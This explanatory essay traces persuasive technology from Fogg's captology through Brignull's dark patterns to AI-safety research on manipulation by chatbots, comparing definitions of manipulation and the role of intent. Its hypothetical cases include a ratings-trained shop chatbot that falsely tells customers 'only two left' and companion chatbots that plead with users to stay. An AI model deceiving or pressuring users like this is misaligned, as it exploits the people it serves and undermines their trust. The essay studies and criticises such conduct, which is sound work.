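# Captology, Dark Patterns and Manipulation by Conversational AI

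## Persuasive technology, dark patterns and manipulation by AI models

Persuasive technologies are interactive systems made, supplied or adopted to change what people think or do. Examples include a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when its wearer eases off and a shopping site that counts down the minutes left on an offer. Three groups have studied such systems, mostly at different times and for different readers. In the 1990s the psychologist B. J. Fogg founded captology, the study of computers as persuasive technologies, for researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), who study how people use computers and how interfaces affect them. From 2010 the designer Harry Brignull collected examples of "dark patterns", designs that use deception, pressure or obstruction to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause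 harm and how to prevent it, turned to manipulation in the 2020s, as large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) began to produce fluent prose.

### Captology

On his website, Fogg traces the idea to a stay in the south of France about thirty-five years ago, when he read Aristotle's *Rhetoric* and concluded that computers would one day do everything Aristotle described. He then ran experiments for his doctorate at Stanford on whether computers could change people's attitudes and behaviour. A 2010 profile in MIT Technology Review dates the word "captology", from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies", to his time at Stanford in 1993. That date looks too early, because according to his website he was at the university only from 1995, and *Captology* (Fogg, 1997) still called the word "newly coined".

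That text was a notice for a discussion meeting at CHI 97, the 1997 edition of a leading HCI conference. Fogg gave wholesome examples, such as a CD-ROM that entices children to eat more vegetables and a handheld organiser that teaches students to be careful with money. He set out to solve a designer's problem. Computers were spreading through daily life, but no discipline had made persuasion by computer a main subject, though advertising and health promotion had each touched on it. A year later, in *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) supplied the first definitions, including the rule that a machine counts as persuasive only if someone behind it intends to persuade.

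Fogg also printed a short table of doubtful cases. One was a slot machine that used animation and narration to make gambling more compelling. Another was an installer that seems to require registration and then dials the manufacturer to pass on the user's personal information, a design that would fit later lists of dark patterns. Fogg asked researchers to act as watchdogs, but his main remedy was education, because he thought people who know the techniques will recognise them. Responsibility came up again at CHI 98, the conference where Fogg presented this paper. Fogg, Bedichevsky and Tester (1998) report in *Persuasive Computing* that just over 40 people, about half of them from industry, attended a meeting there on persuasive computing. The dozen or so who discussed ethics concluded that blame belongs to those who design a technology and those who put it into use, because a computer is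 not a moral agent.

By the time of the 2010 profile, Fogg had consulted for Nike and American Express and taught people who went on to work at Facebook and Google, and he was running persuasion "boot camps" for $1,599 a person. In 2006 he had also warned the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, about the dangers of future persuasive technologies. He renamed his Persuasive Technology Lab the Behavior Design Lab in 2011.

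### Dark patterns

Brignull, who has a doctorate in cognitive science and works on the usability of websites and apps, wanted to expose techniques, whereas Fogg had wanted to understand and improve them. Designers already used the word "antipattern" for bad design that comes from laziness or error. In *Dark Patterns*, a blog post of 8 July 2010, Brignull (2010) proposed that name for bad design crafted with care and a good grasp of psychology. His first examples included budget airlines that add insurance to the customer's basket unasked, and mailing lists that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He asked readers for more examples, but only from respectable firms, because outright scams are clumsy and easy to spot.

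Brignull wrote the post to prepare for a conference talk that September. Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010) reported that in the talk he called for a code of ethics that designers could cite to a pushy boss and customers could cite to a brand. His website, darkpatterns.org, collected examples. In *A paraphrased transcript of my talk at SMX Munich 2013*, he described the term as an "awareness drive" and the site as a place to name and shame offenders, and said that a few had changed their designs out of embarrassment.

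The first audience was other designers and the press, and lawyers came later. According to the page *Dr Harry Brignull* on the Deceptive Patterns site, now at deceptive.design, European and Californian legislation uses vocabulary from Brignull, the site's founder. He now also works as an expert witness in lawsuits over such designs.

### Models that manipulate

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, argued that an AI system limited to producing text could do serious damage. AI safety researchers had mostly pictured an AI system as a delegate that acts in the physical world for its owner, and many assumed that text alone could do little serious harm. The paper listed deceptive and manipulative language among the faults that can arise without anyone intending to deceive, when designers specify something slightly different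 from what they want. Firms have long made the same mistake by rewarding staff for one behaviour while hoping for another.

According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), such an accident becomes likely when a system's reward depends on what people do and the system can easily influence them, because it will then often have an incentive to change them. For example, a recommender system, which chooses the next video or post, can more easily keep a user engaged once that user has become more predictable. "Incentive" here refers to which outputs earn a high score and does not imply that the system wants anything.

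AI companies also worry about misuse, where a person deliberately uses a capable model against other people. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it checks for in new models. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists harmful manipulation alongside help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company calls this threshold exploratory because research on the question is at an early stage.

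Much of that research therefore helps people decide whether a model is safe to release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing procedure for this purpose and reports a trial of it with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

### Kinds of influence

The three literatures share a handful of terms but do not always use them the same way. As an illustration, a gym member comes to the desk to cancel her membership, and the manager would like her to stay.

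If a gym employee truthfully tells a member who wants to cancel that she has been coming three times a week and that a cheaper plan exists, he is persuading her with reasons, because she can check both facts and weigh them. If he sighs that her trainer will be heartbroken after all that work, he is manipulating her, because he is using guilt where he should give reasons. If he tells her the contract runs until December when it ended in June, he is deceiving her. If he refuses to return the bag in her locker until she signs for another year, he is coercing her. If he puts the form for pausing a membership on top of the form for cancelling it, with both in easy reach, he is nudging her.

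Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion broadly as any attempt to change beliefs, feelings or behaviour without force, so it includes manipulation as well as honest argument. They define manipulation as persuasion that works by circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion lies outside persuasion because it forcibly narrows what a person can choose. A nudge changes how the options are arranged. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a post about the same research, contrasts a model that supplies facts for a sound medical decision with one that uses fear to push the patient into a bad one.

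Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and adds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. Even ordinary cases are hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most people would call nagging manipulative, although it is neither hidden nor false. Dressing smartly for an interview seems harmless, even though it gives the employer hardly any reason to believe or do anything.

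Whether nudges are manipulative is also disputed. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily accept an operation described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than one described as having a 10 per cent fatality rate, though the two mean the same thing. The surgeon has to put it one way or the other, so defenders of nudging ask how choosing the more encouraging version could be manipulation. The encyclopedia responds that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

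### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

Several layers shape a chatbot's behaviour. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. That text includes sales patter and emotional blackmail, so the model can produce both. Next, people rate the model's answers. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these ratings, and then gradually adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. Kenton and colleagues explain that this method is attractive because people can use it to train a system for tasks they can judge but cannot demonstrate. The developer, or a business that rents the model, then writes a system prompt: instructions, normally hidden from the user, that come before the conversation and may set a name, a tone or a sales target. These instructions can matter a great deal.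 In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, only the system prompt differed between a model told to use manipulative tactics and the same model given a covert goal without that instruction. The last layer is the product built around the model, which includes the app's notifications, record of earlier chats, price and cancel button.

Designers choose how a web page looks, so if the link for declining an offer is pale grey on white, an investigator can ask who chose the grey and why. But when a chatbot produces a plea for the user to stay a little longer, usually nobody at the company wrote it. The plea may come from the training text, the raters' tastes, a line in the system prompt or a mixture of these, and an outsider cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

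The difference between dark patterns that designers create and manipulation that a model learns in training is real but easy to exaggerate. In his 2013 talk, Brignull said that dark patterns are often attempts to raise a site's conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy or sign up) that have gone wrong in an unhealthy workplace. A firm that tests several versions of a page and keeps whichever sells most can end up with a trick that no one planned. This is somewhat like a training process that keeps whichever answers score best. The product around a chatbot also consists of ordinary screens, and designers still decide where the buttons go.

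### Two tests of transfer

Researchers have already begun to apply older ideas about manipulative design to AI models. Akbulut and colleagues list DarkBench among existing tests of models. It checks chatbots' replies for manipulative design patterns such as sneaking and tactics for retaining users. Whether this kind of borrowing is sound depends on what researchers borrow, a concept or a method of measurement.

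A concept transfers if it picks out the same wrong in the new setting. Take Brignull's airline, which slips insurance into the basket. The customer pays for something she never chose. If a chatbot books her flight and adds insurance unasked, she has suffered exactly that wrong, and the old concept fits. Suppose instead that the chatbot talks up the risk of cancellation until she asks for the insurance herself. The airline makes the same sale, but nobody slipped anything into the basket, and whatever is wrong lies in the advice. Akbulut and colleagues have terms for the two things that have come apart here. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds. Both customers may end up with a policy they do not need, though the process that got them there differs. (The gym member who sees through the sigh and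 cancels anyway has suffered process harm alone.)

A method for studying dark patterns on websites transfers to chatbots if it still measures what it is meant to measure. A photograph of a pre-ticked box on a shop's website is evidence of what every visitor who gets that version of the page sees. A single chatbot reply is much weaker evidence, because the same question may draw a different reply on the next attempt, under another system prompt or after twenty minutes of conversation. Collecting thousands of replies helps, but Akbulut and colleagues stress that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so a test without human participants can record only attempts. Their own experiments do include people, but they call one of their measures "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because it registers any change in what participants believe or do, including change caused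 by honest arguments.

In 1998, Fogg wrote that the theories and methods of psychology "transfer well" to the study of computers, but he considered experiments that compare one medium with another a dead end. Such an experiment can show that a particular program persuades better than a particular pamphlet, but the two differ in too many ways for the result to apply to programs and pamphlets in general. A trial in which a chatbot sells more than a web page would have the same defect. Fogg recommended comparing one aspect of a computing technology with another, which for a chatbot could mean running the same model with and without guilt-tripping messages.

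## Fogg's theory of computers that persuade

Fogg wrote *Persuasive Computers* because attendees at the CHI 97 meeting had struggled to discuss captology without agreed definitions. Much of the eight-page paper explains how to invent products. Fogg expected better ideas to replace his own, but both his critics and his students kept using the paper's terms.

### Three kinds of intent

Fogg started with a rough definition, an interactive technology that changes what people think or do, and then tightened it. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, yet the storm has not persuaded anyone. Persuasion in his sense is an attempt, and an attempt needs someone who intends something. (If an umbrella manufacturer could somehow cause rain, he added, the storm might qualify as a persuasive tactic.)

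Computers have no intentions of their own, so Fogg proposed that a computer's intent comes from people, and he distinguished three kinds by their source. Intent is endogenous when it comes from the makers, such as the designers of the Health Hero video games, who wanted children to look after their health. It is exogenous when it comes from someone who gives the technology to another person, such as a mother who buys her son an electronic organiser hoping he will become more organised. It is autogenous when people adopt a technology to change themselves, as a dieter does with a calorie counter.

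The categories overlap, since the makers of the calorie counter presumably also wanted its buyers to eat less. Fogg conceded this and warned that observers may infer an intention where there is none or miss one that exists. He told researchers to concentrate on endogenous intent, because in those cases the makers have built the persuasive techniques into the product itself, whereas the organiser depends on the mother for most of its persuasive force.

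Under this definition, a program intended to help people quit smoking is a persuasive technology even if no one quits. A spreadsheet that happens to make its users more frugal is not, because its makers didn't intend that effect. A section of Fogg's 2003 book, *Persuasive Technology*, is titled "Persuasion Is Based on Intentions, Not Outcomes". The book also distinguishes macrosuasion, where persuasion is the purpose of the whole product, from microsuasion, where a product with another purpose persuades in small ways. A tax program that congratulates users on their progress is an example of microsuasion.

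### Tools, media and social actors

Fogg argued that how a computer persuades depends on the role it plays for its user at the time, a scheme he called the functional triad. As a tool, a computer makes an action possible or easier. It can persuade by cutting the time, effort or cost of the action, by making people feel capable of it, by giving them information that helps them decide, or by leading them through a task in a way that shapes how they think about it. The heart-rate monitor is a tool because it shows its wearer when to change pace and may make them more confident about exercising.

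As a medium, a computer provides an experience. Fogg's example was HIV Roulette, an exhibit at the Exploratorium museum in San Francisco. Visitors made imaginary choices about sex and then saw how those choices would affect their chances of infection. A leaflet could give the same odds, but the exhibit linked them to choices visitors had just made.

A computer is a social actor when it has lifelike features such as a voice, plays a role such as coach or pet, or follows social conventions such as greeting, apologising and taking turns. Users respond to such a computer in some ways as they would to a person, and it can persuade them through support, disapproval or a sense of what is normal. On the CD-ROM about vegetables, a character called HB urges children to eat more vegetables and praises those who do.

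Most products mix these functions. To show designers how to use the triad, Fogg sketched a recycling bin for office paper. As a tool, the bin would weigh the paper and calculate how many trees the office had saved. As a medium, it would show a picture of a tree that grew as the bin filled. As a social actor, it would thank people aloud, or it could feature a tree that smiled and told funny stories. Separating the functions this way also suits the kind of experiment Fogg recommended, because a researcher can switch off the voice and leave the scale running.

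Fogg's 2003 book divides the tools into seven types and the social cues into five. The tools include "tunneling", which leads the user through a fixed sequence of steps, and conditioning, which rewards the behaviour the designer wants. The social cues are physical appearance, apparent psychology, language, social dynamics such as returning a favour, and roles such as that of an authority. The book also lists advantages computers have over human persuaders, including persistence, anonymity, and the ability to handle huge volumes of data and reach many people at once. Experiments have since compared AI models directly with human persuaders.

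### Behaviour as the measure

Fogg's definition of persuasion covers feelings and thoughts as well as actions, which he considered too broad for a young field. The first of his seven recommendations for research was to treat behaviour change as the test of whether a computer persuades. He reasoned that behaviour is thought harder to change than attitudes, that it matters more to people concerned with practical results, and that researchers can measure it without relying on self-reports. Measuring an attitude usually requires a questionnaire.

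The appropriate behaviour depends on whom the designer wants to influence. Fogg objected to the habit of picturing one person at one machine. He suggested that a parent might judge a family games console by how often the family talk or make eye contact, and that a town might judge a ride-sharing system by local traffic. He also advised against spending much time on desktop programs, because most persuasion happens in everyday life. Ten years later, *BJ Fogg on Persuasive Technology* (Carfi, 2008) reported his prediction that mobile phones would soon be the leading platform for persuasion.

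Behaviour is not always easy to observe, however. Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* describes Pact, an app that made users pay for each missed goal and shared the money among those who had met theirs. One woman gave it up after two weeks because she was eating her fruit and vegetables but kept forgetting to photograph them, so the app had no record of it. Pact's head of marketing said that its 550,000 users met about 92 per cent of their weekly goals, but the users set those goals themselves and chose to bet money on them.

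The same article cites a review of 95 studies of persuasive technology, of which 54.7 per cent reported positive results and another 37.9 per cent partly positive ones. Many of the studies followed people for only a short time, however, so they could not show the lasting changes in behaviour, such as regular exercise, that health campaigners want.

Fogg's measure also has the limit that Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in theirs: it registers honest persuasion and manipulation alike.

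### The Fogg Behavior Model

The 1998 paper offered no general account of when people act. Fogg dates his answer to 2007 and writes it as B=MAP, meaning that behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt occur at the same moment. The formula is a list of conditions, not an equation for calculation. In his 2009 paper on the model, he called the prompt a "trigger". He usually draws the model as a graph, with motivation on one axis, ability on the other and a curve between them. Prompts succeed above the curve and fail below it, so someone who badly wants to do something will tolerate some difficulty, and someone who hardly cares may still do it if it is easy enough.

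Suppose a woman pays £12 a month for a film service she no longer watches. On Sunday evening she notices the charge on her bank statement. The statement is a prompt and the money is a motive, but she lacks the ability to cancel because the company accepts cancellations only by telephone during office hours. On Monday morning she could call, and she would still like to save the £12, but she has put the statement away and nothing reminds her. She keeps paying because the prompt, motive and ability were never all present at the same time.

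A company that wanted to help her could email her a reminder before each payment, with a one-click cancellation link. A company that wanted to keep her could change any of the same three conditions. It could stop sending reminders, which removes the prompt, or keep the telephone line, which reduces her ability, or offer three months at half price, which weakens her motive for leaving. The model describes all of these equally well but doesn't distinguish the fair ones from the unfair ones. The discount gives her a reason to stay, whereas the telephone line only makes leaving harder, and anyone who objects to the telephone line needs grounds from outside the model.

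According to Fogg's web page *Fogg Behavior Model*, the model applies to people of all ages and cultures, and when a behaviour does not occur, at least one of the three elements is missing. The second claim is difficult to refute, because if the woman has a reminder and an easy button and still does not cancel, one can always conclude that she did not want to enough. Unless someone measures motivation and ability beforehand, the model works as a checklist for designers and predicts rather little. The page also mentions more than 1,900 academic publications that refer to the model, but a publication can refer to the model without testing it.

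When MIT Technology Review asked Fogg in 2010 whether he was simply systematising the obvious, he said that he was, because people design around poor ideas of what causes behaviour. By then he had built an online tool that sorted behaviour into 15 types and helped organisations find a suitable trigger. Designers have had mixed results with such methods. Looking back over ten years in *Persuasive Design*, Toxboe (2026) finds that many product teams still rely on isolated behavioural tweaks, and that their results level off or turn into shallow gamification (the use of points and badges borrowed from games).

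### The ethics of persuasion by machine

Besides the slot machine and the prying installer, the 1998 table of doubtful technologies lists a system that records what employees do on the web and one that checks whether restaurant staff wash their hands after using the toilet. For each entry, Fogg noted who stands to gain and who stands to lose. Usually a company gains money or information while individuals lose money, privacy or trust. The hand-washing monitor is an exception, because diners gain and only the staff lose. Fogg admitted that the exercise was highly subjective.

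Fogg doubted that one ethical system would suit every designer, because values vary widely, but he thought all persuasive computing should avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. He wanted researchers to act as watchdogs who identify persuasive products and techniques, examine their intended effects and side effects, and publish the findings. If a product proved harmful, they should take action or urge others to.

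A year later the Stanford lab produced a fuller code. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, separated a persuader's intent from the motive behind it. Three people might all try to get a stranger to eat more fruit, one for the stranger's health, another for the profits of the family farm and another in the hope that he will bite into a bad one. Their intent is identical and their motives are not. The article asks designers to examine their motives, their methods and the likely outcomes, and it sets out eight principles:

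- The outcome a designer aims at should be one that would be acceptable without the technology.
- The designer's motives should be ones that would be acceptable in ordinary persuasion.
- Designers must take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted.
- They must treat users' privacy with at least as much respect as their own.
- Anything that passes personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny.
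- Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
- The technology must not misinform.
- Designers should never try to persuade people to do something that they would not consent to be persuaded to do themselves.

Some of these principles conflict. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl a lower weight than her real one, to reduce the risk of an eating disorder. The goal is good and telling her would spoil the effect, so the exception to the disclosure rule might excuse the secrecy. But the rule against misinforming still forbids the scale, and the article defends that result by arguing that a user who discovers one device's deception may stop trusting others. The last principle, which the article calls the golden rule, also has a gap. It requires designers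 to accept the end themselves but not the means, so a designer who would be happy to take up running could in good conscience frighten other people into it.

Each year the lab also asked students for "dark side" designs, fictional products with troubling implications. One, My Secret Pal, was a doll that told children its secrets. Children would naturally tell it theirs in return, and their parents could search the record later.

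The ethics chapter of the 2003 book turned the gain-and-loss table into a seven-step procedure, which ends with the analyst acknowledging her own values and assumptions. In the same chapter, Fogg discussed vulnerable groups and listed conditioning and surveillance among the methods that "raise red flags". He also listed six concerns specific to persuasive computers. Their novelty can hide their purpose, and they can exploit the good reputation of computers in general. They can be tirelessly persistent, and they control which responses are open to the user. They can affect people's emotions but have none that people could affect in return, and they cannot take responsibility.

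### The Stanford lab and its critics

Fogg's lab grew out of his doctoral research, for which his advisers included the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and the communication researcher Clifford Nass. The Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab's *About the Persuasive Tech Lab* dates his doctoral studies to 1993–1997, gives his thesis title as "Charismatic Computers", and dates the lab's founding to 1998. If those dates are right, the word "captology" could date from 1993, despite the later starting date on his website.

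Fogg gave his 2006 warning to the Federal Trade Commission in a video, which the agency showed on 6 November during a panel on how companies would use growing computing power. The panel took place the day before the session recorded in the Federal Trade Commission's *Protecting Consumers in the Next Tech-ade* (2006). Fogg now calls the video his "formal testimony". In a statement for the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab, he directs viewers to the tenth minute, where he discusses the political use of persuasion profiles, which are records of the tactics that work on each person. He adds that the message "rings true more and more every day".

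Atkinson (2006) reviewed Fogg's book critically in *Captology: A Critical Review*, recommending changes to the functional triad and coining the word "compusuasion" for unintended changes in behaviour or attitude that result from a persuasive design. Fogg's definition had left such effects unnamed. Atkinson also wanted programs to reveal the designer's intent when a user begins, a stricter requirement than the 1999 code, which made an exception for good causes.

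Bran Knowles, a researcher at Lancaster University, argued more broadly in the Pacific Standard article that Fogg's approach requires users to accept that the designer has picked the right behaviour, without requiring the designer to have seriously debated the choice. She had faced this problem while working on BARTER, an app that encouraged people in Lancaster to spend money locally by showing them where it went. Economists might dispute whether local spending makes a town richer, and her team could not ask every resident for consent, so they interviewed residents and shopkeepers instead. According to the article, searches for "ethics" and "manipulation" on the lab's website returned nothing.

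A more popular charge is that the lab taught industry to make products people cannot put down. A 2016 profile of Fogg, for example, was titled *the scientists who make apps addictive*. Much of the evidence comes from a ten-week course on Facebook apps that he helped to teach in 2007. The students had no budget, yet according to Carfi people installed their apps more than 16 million times and used them more than a million times a day. Some of the 75 students made a lot of money before the course ended, and Fogg later described 2007 as a time when "you could walk in and collect gold". One of Instagram's founders had also been his student.

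People who learned Fogg's methods went on to build popular products, but that does not show that the methods made those products habit-forming. Companies had other ways to achieve that. MIT Technology Review's *Technology and Persuasion* describes GSN, which offers free games and earns more from advertisements and virtual goods the longer people play. GSN uses data on its players to shape its persuasive tactics, and a company with enough data can find out what keeps people playing without any theory of persuasion.

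In his reply, a statement for the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab, Fogg lists the lab's work on ethics: teaching from 1997, the 1998 paper, a conference panel and the code in 1999, the chapter in his book, a half-day conference and the 2006 video. He also claims credit for championing a former student, Tristan Harris, who became a well-known critic of the industry. In *What Is Ethical Persuasion?*, Harris (2017) argued that evolution has left people open to persuasion, much as it left them craving sugar, salt and fat, which were once scarce. Fogg's list is a fair answer to the charge that he ignored ethics, but it doesn't answer Knowles's question about who decides what users ought to do.

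Fogg's later work comes closer to an answer. He says that in 2009 his interests moved from persuasive technology to human behaviour in general, and especially health habits. This led to "behavior design", which aims to help people do what they already want to do. In the terms he used in 1998, this is a move from endogenous towards autogenous intent, since the goal is supposed to come from the user. But a company can easily convince itself that its customers already want what it sells. To check, an observer would have to ask the customers, and so rely on the self-reports that Fogg had hoped to avoid.

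### Chatbots in Fogg's terms

Fogg's social-actor role fits chatbots closely. They greet people, apologise, take turns and play coach or companion, and many have a voice. They can supply four of the five social cues in Fogg's book through words alone, and some products add the fifth, a physical appearance, by giving the chatbot a face. Chatbots can also easily praise users, and Fogg ran an experiment on computers that flatter in the 1990s. They can serve in his other two roles as well, as tools when they fill in a form and as media when they let someone rehearse a difficult conversation with her boss.

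Most of the six concerns from 2003 also apply to chatbots. A chatbot can persist indefinitely, and people who trust computers to do arithmetic may trust a chatbot to give advice. The concern about controlling the user's responses fits less well, because a chatbot user can type anything, while a shopper on a website can click only the buttons the designer has provided. The company still decides, however, whether a typed request to cancel a subscription has any effect.

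Inherited intent is harder to apply to chatbots. Suppose a companion chatbot answers "goodnight" with a plea to stay a little longer. If an employee wrote an instruction to delay goodbyes, the intent is endogenous. If a father gives his lonely son the app hoping he will practise talking to people, the father's intent is exogenous. If a user asks the chatbot to nag her about going for a run, her intent is autogenous. But if the plea emerged from training and nobody asked for it, Fogg's definition does not count it as persuasion, even though it may well keep people talking, because it has no more intent behind it than a rainstorm does.

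One can look for the intent earlier, in what the company rewarded during training. A company that rewarded its model for long conversations intended to change what people do, even if it left the means to the training process. It resembles the umbrella manufacturer who makes it rain. A company that rewarded only the answers its raters liked can more plausibly say it didn't expect the pleas. Suppose this second company notices the pleas after release, sees that they lengthen conversations and leaves them in. Fogg's definition covers people who distribute a technology as well as people who create it, so from then on the company arguably has the intent, and the pleas become persuasion even though their wording hasn't changed.

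The 1999 code handles this case better because it does not make blame depend on intent. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold designers at fault for a bad outcome they did not intend only if they could reasonably have predicted it. Someone who urges a stranger to eat a kumquat is not to blame if the stranger turns out to have a rare and fatal allergy, but would be if the allergy were common. For a chatbot, blame would then depend on what its developer could have found out by testing it before release. Some later definitions of manipulation go further and do not require intent at all.

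## Definitions of manipulation and the question of intent

Researchers who define manipulation disagree most about whether it has to be intentional. An invented case makes their definitions easier to compare. An online camping shop runs a chatbot that advises customers, who can rate each conversation from one to five stars. The shop's software keeps adjusting the model towards replies that earn high ratings. After some months the chatbot tells almost everyone that there are "only two left" of whatever they are looking at. Nobody at the shop wrote the line or has noticed it. It earns good ratings, perhaps because customers are pleased to think they bought one of the last items. One evening Ruth asks about a £180 tent, of which the warehouse holds 340. She had planned to compare prices overnight, but the chatbot tells her that only two are left, so she buys the tent at once and gives the chatbot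 five stars.

### Designers who know what they are doing

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. The line about the tent misled Ruth, but no designer knew of it, so by this definition the chatbot contains no dark pattern. That changes once an employee reads the chat logs and leaves the line in, as it does for the companion chatbot's pleas under Fogg's definition. Ruth's lawyer might reply that "knowingly" applies only to confusing users. But the definition still requires the designers to do the confusing, obstructing or manipulating, and the shop's designers did nothing to Ruth except switch on a training process.

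Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from research papers, regulators' reports and legislation. They counted eight that require designers to act intentionally, four that require a benefit to the service and four that require harm to users. The count of eight may be a little high, because two of those definitions come from American legislation and the wording quoted from it mentions an interface's "substantial effect". Some definitions do not fit the examples given with them. Several describe dark patterns as tricks or deception, but nagging involves nothing false or hidden, and neither does a button that makes customers decline an offer in words chosen to shame them.

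Some definitions of dark patterns don't require intent. *Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) defines them as interfaces that benefit an online service by leading users into decisions they might not otherwise make. Ruth's purchase fits, because the shop gained a sale and she would otherwise have waited. But the definition fits equally well if a shop truthfully says it has two tents left and a customer hurries to buy one. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) has a similarly broad definition, which covers open as well as covert influence. One of its examples is a design that presents a product as scarce when it may be plentiful. A definition that leaves out intent needs another way to distinguish the false notice from the honest one.

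The six attributes that Mathur and colleagues use to describe dark patterns can do this. Four concern the choices on offer. A design can make one option harder to take than another (asymmetric), remove options (restrictive), treat some users worse than others (disparate treatment) or hide how it influences people (covert). The other two concern information. A design can create false beliefs (deceptive), or obscure or delay facts that users need (information hiding). The chatbot's line is deceptive because it gives Ruth a false belief about the stock, whatever anyone at the shop intended. In their table, scarcity messages may have any of three attributes, but none is required, so the table allows for the honest notice.

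### Four grounds for objecting

The attributes describe a design but do not explain what is wrong with it. Mathur and colleagues therefore give four reasons people object to dark patterns, and these can lead to different judgments about the same sale.

A design is objectionable on grounds of individual welfare if it benefits the designer but causes the user to lose money, privacy, or time and attention. Ruth lost £30 if another shop had the tent for £150, but if £180 was the best price anywhere, she lost nothing and saved an evening of searching. Mathur and colleagues admit that this objection needs a baseline that is hard to establish, because preferences are unstable and differ between people. Critics add that all marketing shapes preferences to some degree.

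Collective welfare covers competition, clear prices, trust in markets and unforeseen social consequences. The chatbot harms collective welfare even if Ruth got a bargain, because shoppers who have met too many false claims of scarcity stop believing true ones, and honest shops lose sales. Anyone who objects on this ground needs a way to weigh such diffuse harms against a design's benefits, and has to decide whether vulnerable groups should count for more.

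A design can also frustrate the aims of existing regulation. This may be the easiest objection to sustain against the chatbot, because consumer law has long prohibited false statements about goods. Researchers also find rules easier than principles to turn into measurements. But the objection depends on a more basic one, since a rule against lying about stock is good only if such lying was already wrong.

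Mathur and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean a person's right to act on her own reasons. Ruth acted on a reason that the chatbot made up, even if she likes the tent. The autonomy objection captures what bothers most people about dark patterns, but it rules out interference that leaves people better off, and it assumes that people deliberate much more than they have time to. It also doesn't distinguish a violation from an ordinary persuasive advertisement. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it with evidence.

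None of these objections depends on what a designer meant to do. Ruth's £30 and the honest shop's lost sales are the same whether a manager wrote the line or a training process produced it. If a definition of dark patterns is meant to identify objectionable designs, this is a reason to leave intent out of it.

### Hidden influence

Some philosophers and privacy scholars argue instead that being hidden is what makes influence manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) take this view in *Online Manipulation*. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Later papers on AI often quote another version of the definition, which begins "intentionally and covertly". Under that version, the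 chatbot did not manipulate Ruth, since nobody intended anything. If "intentionally" is dropped, the answer depends on whether the influence on her was covert.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to stay hidden for a message to be manipulative: the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message came about. Ruth could read every word of the message, but she did not know that it was false or that the chatbot produced it because earlier customers had rewarded it. Yet if a hidden origin were enough, any unlabeled text from an AI model, including a correct answer about tent pegs, would be manipulative.

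Klenk also gives examples of manipulation that is not hidden. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home, and the buyers know why. Subscribers who struggle to cancel a service know that the company is wearing them down. Conversely, much hidden influence seems harmless, because people make many everyday decisions using mental shortcuts they are not aware of.

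He also has a moral objection. If manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, so the natural remedy is to teach victims to spot it instead of regulating the people responsible. Recent work on chatbots leans this way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and tests an interface that tells users about manipulation as it happens. Such a tool could well have helped Ruth, but it would do less for the subscriber, who has already noticed the problem and still cannot cancel.

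Carroll and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that manipulation probably has to be covert. They reason that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and someone who knows about it and does not accept it has been coerced, so only hidden influence can be manipulation. This argument has trouble with a home buyer who notices the smell of cookies baked for a viewing, resents it and warms to the house anyway, because that buyer has not been coerced in any ordinary sense. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's proposal in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) seems more sensible. They treat covertness as something that usually accompanies manipulation and can serve as a rough measure of it, as long as one watches for cases where it misleads.

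Ruth's case is also a problem for another popular test, whether an influence bypasses reason. She reasoned well from a false premise, since buying a tent tonight is sensible if you want it and it is about to sell out. She took the premise on trust, but people learn most of what they know that way, and as Klenk observes, accepting testimony from a source that seems credible does not usually make anyone a victim. This is why definitions based on damage to reasoning tend to mention false information separately.

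### From the gatekeeper to the star rating

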